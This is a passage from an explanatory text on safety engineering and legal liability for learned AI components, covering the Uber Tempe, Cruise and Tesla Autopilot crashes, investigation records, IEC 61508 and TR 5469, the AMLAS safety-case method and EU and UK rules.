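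| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels were component errors, some of which Uber had to expect from a system under development, but the design around the classifier made them dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

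The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, needless braking. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and the operator was meant to take over, but it did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Because it could not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

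A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

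The Volvo had its own emergency braking, a conventional safety layer. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

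That left Vasquez as the only protection. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year. The division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which shows that a long record without a death provides little evidence about a rare combination of events.

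The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing and weak state oversight as contributing factors. These findings do not assign blame, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

Only Vasquez faced criminal consequences. A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and ordered restitution for any economic loss to victims (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's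 governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

### The dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

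The taxi had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. It accelerated while she crossed its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. The paths it forecast for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. Braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided hitting her. The software sent its braking command half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

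The taxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact, and the taxi began to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping. It reached 7.7 mph before the software detected a wheel slipping, which the woman's legs had caused, and stopped the car. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The engineering consultants Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure. However, the taxi's fallback of pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software could not reliably check whether anyone was there. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi's video within about five seconds and could see it pulling over. The taxi did not need their approval to move, but Koopman argues that it should have.

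Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released, staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, and from another report ten days after the crash.

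Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people, and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco). A company-commissioned investigation can uncover a lot, but the company sets its limits. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

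The table combines this settlement with a penalty announced by NHTSA, a state fine reported by Claims Journal (2024), and the suspension described in Cruise's own account.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless permits | Included failure to disclose the dragging |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, the maximum | Withholding information for 15 days |
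| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False record |

The fines total about $2.1 million and were all for Cruise's reporting, not its car's driving. The main regulatory response to the design fault was a recall of the software in 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision (NHTSA). Cruise also reportedly settled with the injured woman (ABC7 News, *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident*, 2024). Several executives lost their jobs, but the company was the only defendant in the criminal case.

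### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the law treats the person at the wheel as the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

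McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, and Tesla blamed him for the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly and encouraged too much trust in it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's share of total losses of about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

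Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the appeals court that the verdict would expand product liability into a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

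If the verdict stands, a manufacturer can owe damages for making a foreseeable human lapse more dangerous, even when the human is mostly to blame. The 33% is a jury's judgement of responsibility, not the probability that different software would have prevented the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system they had little power to control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, she traced this pattern through the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

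The Tempe case partly fits this pattern. Uber removed the second operator, the automatic braking and the warning, and the remaining operator, Vasquez, received the only conviction. But she broke a clear rule that she could have followed, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death, so there was some basis for blaming her. The stronger criticism is that the managers faced no comparable legal response for relying on a kind of attention that people are known to be bad at sustaining.

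The evidence that people are poor at noticing automation's failures is old and consistent. In a 1993 experiment cited by the NTSB, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Even the more reliable version of the system missed one fault in eight, far more than a good industrial controller would. The NTSB also cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rarer, so improving a system can make its supervisor less effective.

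Suppose the learned controller in the illustrative refrigeration plant makes a dangerous request once per 1,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year will be on duty for about two a year. If an improved controller makes one per 100,000 hours, the same person will be on duty for about one in 50 years of work, and may never have practised the response.

A company that runs a plant has a duty to run it safely and cannot hand that duty to a software supplier. The company chooses the staffing, maintains the equipment and can shut the plant down. If buying a learned controller ended the company's duty, nobody on site would have a strong reason to question the controller. In Britain, employees must also take reasonable care for themselves and others.

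It is fair to hold an individual employee to this duty only if they had enough time, information and authority to act. On the hot afternoon used in earlier examples, the pressure rises by 0.3 bar a minute at full load. An alarm at 15 bar gives an operator 3 minutes and 20 seconds before the pressure reaches 16 bar. An alarm at 15.8 bar gives only 40 seconds, so an owner who relies on it has in effect chosen to have no human protection.

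### The missing record from buildings and plants

There appears to be no well-documented case of a learned controller causing a serious accident in a building or an industrial plant. This is probably partly because such controllers are still few and most work behind conventional protection, but many failures would also stay hidden under the reporting rules.

US workplace rules on hazardous chemicals cover refrigeration plants with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia. Owners must investigate serious releases and near misses and keep the findings for five years, but they don't have to publish them. In Britain, the duty to report depends on the injury or the type of equipment failure, not on the type of controller. If a shutdown works, there may be no report at all. When there is an official report, it might record that a relief valve opened after a compressor ran too long, without anyone having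 asked why the controller had requested full load.

The rule of three can allow for this. Let r be the fraction of dangerous failures that become public and name the learned controller as a cause. After T hours with no such report, the 95% limit on the failure rate is

3 / (r × T)

If 1,000 plants run for a year, a total of 8.76 million hours, and r is 5%, the limit is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would allow 60 dangerous failures in that year. In practice nobody knows r, or even how many plants have learned controllers, so the empty record cannot support any numerical claim.

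Road vehicle incidents are better documented because NHTSA requires reports on crashes involving automated driving, including what happened afterwards. The agency discovered Cruise's omission by requesting the video. The National Academies recommend regular reporting of crashes and near misses to an independent body in each field, as in civil aviation. Their proposal covers incidents in which a learned component misinterpreted its surroundings, but an owner often cannot know whether that happened until someone has investigated. A rule that required reports of every trip and forced handover while a learned controller was running would miss fewer incidents.

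### Dividing responsibility

Several organisations usually share control of a learned system. If pressure in the refrigeration plant reached 16 bar and the plant released ammonia that injured a technician, lawyers would examine what each organisation had decided.

| Party | What it controls | A failure it might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, model and updates | A model that requests full load when a fan has stopped |
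| Integrator | Sensors, permitted ranges and the safety layer | No sensor on the fans, or a shared pressure sensor |
| Plant owner | Maintenance, staffing and changes to the plant | Running for weeks with a broken fan |
| Individual operator | Response to alarms, within the owner's procedures | Silencing an alarm without looking at it |

Contracts can divide the cost of an incident among the companies involved, but they do not bind an injured technician. A negligence claim requires proof that someone was careless, which is difficult when the mistake lies somewhere in a neural network.

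The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Several rules matter for learned components:

- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.
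- A manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while these are under its control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified part. A plant owner who retrains a controller could therefore become its manufacturer in law.
- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that one is likely.

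The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the plant's owner would have to rely on contracts to recover the cost of spoiled food. Manufacturers in most member states can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a supplier may try this defence after a rare failure. The defence should be weak when known methods, such as a search in simulation, could have found the fault, even if the supplier never used them.

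It is harder to decide whether a single failure proves a defect. A controller that meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour will still fail occasionally, so its maker can argue that the public was never entitled to expect perfection. The injured person can answer that a reasonable design would have included a fan sensor. Courts will probably find the second argument easier to assess because it concerns a specific choice rather than a statistical average.

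Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility before an accident happens. For each approved self-driving vehicle, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is in control. That person must still take over after a proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator oversees vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays injured people first and can then seek the money from the manufacturer.

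The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and it creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Act's immunity applies only to approved vehicles, so it would not have helped Vasquez, whose vehicle was a prototype, or McGee, whose car had driver assistance. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

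### Records for an investigator

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber had recorded each classification, predicted path and planned action, along with video of the operator. The Volvo's own recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds, and they held no data on its emergency braking because that feature was switched off.

Such data were hard to obtain in the Tesla case. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from a chip in the car. Tesla later acknowledged that it had held a copy on its servers.

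To reconstruct a decision by the refrigeration controller, an investigator would need:

- the raw sensor readings and the values that reached the model after any filtering or filling of gaps
- the exact version of the model and its software, and any random numbers used to choose the output
- the output, the limit that the safety layer calculated, and the command that the PLC finally sent
- measurements showing what the compressor and fans then did
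- the alarms and screens that the operator saw, and the operator's actions
- changes to settings, sensors and software, with the name of whoever approved them

All of these need timestamps from the same clock, because a difference of a few seconds could reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. A language model's log must also include the full prompt, and the supplier has to keep the old version of the model available. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a plant. Fifty readings of eight bytes each, for 105,000 decisions a year, take up only 42 megabytes. Camera images take up far more, so vehicle makers usually keep them only around unusual events. A failure that the software does not recognise may not trigger a recording.

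With these records, an investigator can run the same model on the same inputs, then change one thing at a time. If the model still requests full load after the investigator corrects a false pressure reading, the sensor was not the only cause. Uber did something similar when it simulated the crash with software it had developed six months later. The new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber had written that version knowing how the crash had happened, so the result is good evidence that it had repaired this fault but weak evidence about whether the software would fail in other ways.

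The Cruise investigation also shows the value of logging who views evidence. A contractor's photographs of the scene were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. the next day, and more than 100 employees opened the database that day or later. The database did not record which of them viewed the photographs, so Quinn Emanuel could not use it to establish who had seen the signs of dragging before the meetings with regulators.

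## Standards, regulators and safety cases

After an accident, investigators and courts compare what engineers did with what their profession expected, which they look for mainly in standards. Committees of specialists write standards and national bodies vote on them, so each standard records what experts could agree on at the time. Much of that agreement comes from experience of accidents and successful projects, with less support from measured evidence. Engineers have good statistics on how often valves stick, but few on how much a recommended programming method lowers the failure rate of software. They have even less evidence about learned components. In 2024, the IET found no generally agreed body of knowledge about what would be enough to assure the safety of such components.

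### What IEC 61508 allows

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part grades techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level. That entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, and it was not written with today's neural networks in mind. A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after explaining why and persuading the assessor.

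A third edition of IEC 61508 is almost finished. Voting on its general requirements and its software part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition uses three technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469 to define its scope for AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It classifies an AI component by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The table lists the roles, called usage levels, with examples from the illustrative refrigeration plant.

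| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to stop the compressor |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that warns technicians of a drifting pressure sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, with the same distinction | A language model that drafts the shutdown program |
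| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller, which can cause more shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety system, and isolated from it | A network that forecasts the electricity bill |

Engineers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties that the component needs and methods to demonstrate them. For Class III, nobody can yet do that. The class depends on the methods available, so a technology can move to a lower-numbered class as methods improve. A small network with a few inputs probably belongs in Class II, partly because verifiers can now prove some of its properties, while a large language model looks like Class III.

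A draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from BSI, Britain's national standards body, would apply the third edition of IEC 61508 to Class I software without extra requirements. Class II software would also have to meet the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft offers no such route for Class III software, although a SIL could still apply to the hardware that runs it.

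A developer with a Class II component cannot follow the new edition's route without TS 22440. ISO and IEC approved work on the specification in September 2023 to turn TR 5469 into preliminary requirements, and the IET gave 2026 as the planned publication date.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes AI, but not to the report's levels or classes. The report describes AI as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. It treats the algorithm as ordinary software that existing standards can usually handle.

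Ladkin tests this picture against an experimental NASA fighter, whose neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces and could help the pilot fly a damaged aircraft. The part that used the knowledge was itself a neural network, and it gave commands instead of predictions, so a wrong command could endanger the aircraft directly. Ladkin concludes that neither the standards nor TR 5469 adequately addresses the safety of such adaptive controllers.

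How strong the criticism is depends on the design. Luo's cooling controller fits the report's description quite well, because neural networks predict what will happen and a conventional program searches for the best command. A reinforcement-learning policy that outputs a compressor load fits less well. One could call the network the model and the code that runs it the algorithm, but then almost all the risk lies in the model, so the reassurance about the algorithm is worth little.

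### Government advice to plant owners

CISA and ASD's ACSC published more direct guidance in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

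The agencies give reasons for this but no failure rates. They warn of invented facts, slow responses, and trouble that can escalate before an operator notices it. This last risk also limits what a person in the loop can do. On a hot afternoon, the refrigeration plant can reach its pressure limit within minutes, so the return to conventional control has to be automatic. A person can usefully approve slower decisions, such as a new model or a wider range of permitted loads.

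Staff also need to practice using the fallback, since the agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant without it. An owner could run the refrigeration plant on its old rules for one day a month to test the equipment and give the staff practice.

### The redesign that the National Academies want

A National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. According to the committee, these components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, so they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee wants developers to redesign them to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain.

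The redesign starts with a catalogue of scenarios that together cover the domain. Developers set an accuracy target for each one, stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and specify the training data needed to reach it. A separate team collects its own data and tests the component in every scenario. The component's stated confidence must also match its accuracy, so that outputs given 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time.

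This would prevent good results on ordinary days from masking poor results on dangerous ones, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose the target for hot afternoons with a failed condenser fan were at most one bad decision in 100. By the rule of three, the testers would need 300 decisions under those conditions with no bad ones. The refrigeration plant produces 20 a year, so this would take 15 years, even if each decision counted as a separate test. In practice, the testers would have to stage or simulate most of the cases.

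The committee also calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, which suggests that the redesign is more a research programme than a procedure ready for use. However, the conclusion is about components, and a plant can still meet its safety target even if its learned controller falls far short of that target, provided the protection around the controller is good enough.

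### A safety case in six stages

To build a safety case, engineers break its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with a test result, a proof or a record. They also write down the assumptions, because the argument holds only where they are true.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, does this for a single learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with a hypothetical network that finds stop signs in a car's video:

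1. **Scope.** Engineers identify the hazards and give the component its share of the system's safety requirements. The network has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It may report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and must place real ones to within 1.2 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measures that suit machine learning. Here the network must score at least 0.90 on a standard scale that combines finding, labelling and locating objects, and must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and other difficult conditions.
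3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not appear on British roads. It also adds artificial images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones.
4. **Training.** Developers train many candidate networks, record the reasons for each choice, and select the one with the best balance between missed and false detections.
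5. **Verification.** Other people test that network on data its developers have not used, including deliberately hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They add mathematical proofs where they can.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the car's own computer, which stores its parameters less precisely, and repeat the tests there. They then monitor whether the assumptions remain true in use.

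A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage has a template for the argument, with blanks for the claims and evidence, so an assessor can see what is missing.

A team can fill in every template and still choose a poor requirement. Suppose the network misses 5% of frames and a car sees each sign in ten frames. If the misses were independent, the car would miss a sign in all ten frames about once in 10¹³ signs. But the network may miss a snow-covered sign in every frame. If the testers pool frames from many signs, a network that misses every frame of one sign in 20 could still meet the 95% requirement. An assessor has to notice this at the second stage, because passing test results at the fifth would not reveal it.

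The requirement for complete data is also demanding. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, not counting snow.

Other teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian braking system and medical software. The team working on one medical tool, which diagnoses prostate cancer, discovered a new hazard only during deployment: the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. These projects show that engineers can carry out the method and learn from it, but not that systems assured this way have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. They leave reinforcement learning to future work, although one team has applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends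 treatment for sepsis.

### A safety case for the refrigeration plant

An AMLAS argument has to fit inside a safety case for the whole system. For the refrigeration plant, the main claim is that the pressure reaches 16 bar less often than once in 10⁷ hours. The version below is for a plant with a safety layer in the PLC and a separate high-pressure switch.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The learned controller makes at most one dangerous request per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without one, under representative conditions |
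| 2. The safety layer fails to stop at most one request in 10,000 | 30,000 bench tests and a proof of its logic |
| 3. Sensor faults defeat the layer at most once in 10⁵ hours | Sensor failure data and maintenance records |
| 4. The pressure switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands | Manufacturer's data and regular tests |
| **5. Whatever defeats the layer does not also defeat the switch (weakest claim)** | **Design review and inspection** |
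| 6. The first five claims stay true as the plant changes | Change control, monitoring and repeated tests |

The first four claims give the rate calculated earlier, about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or a tenth of the target. The learned controller contributes little to this rate, which would rise by only about 9% if the controller's dangerous requests were ten times as common.

The fifth claim is much more sensitive. The layer fails about once in 11 years, and if a shared cause disabled the switch on 1% of those occasions, the plant would miss its target. A technician might calibrate the sensor and the switch with the same faulty gauge, or leave a valve closed on a pipe that serves both. Showing from operation alone that such causes are rare enough would take about 340 failures of the layer, none involving a shared cause, or some 3,800 years at a single plant. The owner has to rely on engineers who examine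 the pipes, wiring and maintenance procedures for anything the two devices share.

### Confirmation bias

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases on the grounds that people arguing that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She argued that safety engineers should instead try to show how a system could be dangerous, as hazard analysis traditionally does.

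The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. This assumption weakened their search for faults, including the one that caused the accident.

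Defenders of safety cases reply that this bias affects any assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Haddon-Cave wanted to make safety cases shorter and more focused, not abolish them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and keeping each open until someone answers it. "The same gauge calibrated both devices" would be a good defeater for the refrigeration plant's fifth claim.

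The reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and can delay the project. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who failed to stop it. Since neither side has much experimental evidence, the sensible precaution is to pay someone outside the project to look for ways the pressure could reach 16 bar, and to circulate the findings within the company before anyone approves the plant.

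### Driverless cars and aircraft

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led work on its first edition. The standard contains long lists of topics that a case must address, from machine learning to maintenance and pedestrian behaviour, and calls for an independent assessment of how thoroughly the case covers them. Such a list might have prompted Uber's engineers to plan for people who cross outside a crosswalk. However, the standard sets no maximum crash rate, leaves developers to decide how to argue each point, and states that conformity does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

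The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a more prescriptive approach, because it has to approve aircraft before they fly. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. What EASA calls "learning assurance" requires applicants to define the operating domain, manage the data, control the training and check that the installed model keeps the properties of the trained one. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance based on this work.

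EASA's 2024 guidance assumes that a model stops learning before approval, so Luo's cooling controller, which the team retrained every day, would not qualify. UL 4600 gives developers more freedom to update a system if they keep the safety case up to date, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Neither supplies the crash or failure counts needed to support a claim about rare failures, so that evidence still has to come from operation, simulation or proof.

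### Which rules are binding

Most of these documents are not law. The CISA guidance is voluntary, and IEC 61508 becomes binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires it. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a product complies. Ladkin points out, however, that courts treat even purely informative reports as guidance on what the profession considers good practice.

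The EU's Machinery Regulation will be binding from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour fully or partly evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Any machine with self-evolving control must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer or owner may have to show the authorities.

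"Self-evolving" clearly describes a component that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether the term also covers a network that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes, so a cautious manufacturer would ask an assessment body early. The refrigeration plant's learned controller should not fall into this category because it performs no safety function. A learned pressure shutdown could, so the regulation gives manufacturers another reason to use an ordinary switch.

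The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This list covers district heating networks but not cold stores. According to the Act's preamble, such components protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to work. A learned pressure monitor in a heating network would probably count, while a controller that only saves fuel might not. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks and data quality, keep logs, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

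As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting standards were not ready. An owner planning an installation needs to check the amended timetable. Even if a plant complies with both laws, its owner can still owe damages for an accident.

### Exclusion or a route to approval

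Some authorities would keep certain learned components out of safety functions. They have a good case where a conventional device is sufficient. A pressure switch, for example, is cheap and engineers understand how it fails, while a neural network would bring little benefit and add new ways to fail. A wrong approval is also hard to undo once thousands of plants depend on it. Meanwhile, Britain's nuclear regulator has commissioned work on how to assess AI, including the Adelard study of monitors.

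Exclusion is a bigger problem where no conventional device can do the job. A driverless car cannot recognise pedestrians without a learned component, so a strict ban would rule out the car, even one that injures fewer people than human drivers do. A ban can also encourage owners to call a component "not safety-related" and give it less scrutiny, even though it may affect safety indirectly (usage level C). EASA and TS 22440 aim to avoid these problems by defining what evidence would be enough to accept a learned component.

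Approval could reasonably start with components that can add protection but not remove it. Suppose the refrigeration plant's fixed gas detectors miss one ammonia leak in ten, and a camera with a learned leak detector catches half of those. If either system can stop the plant, the two together miss one leak in 20. A mistake by the camera system might cause a needless stop, but it could not prevent the fixed detectors from working. But the owner would have to keep maintaining the fixed detectors, and the regulator would have to refuse any later request to remove them on the grounds that the camera had performed well.
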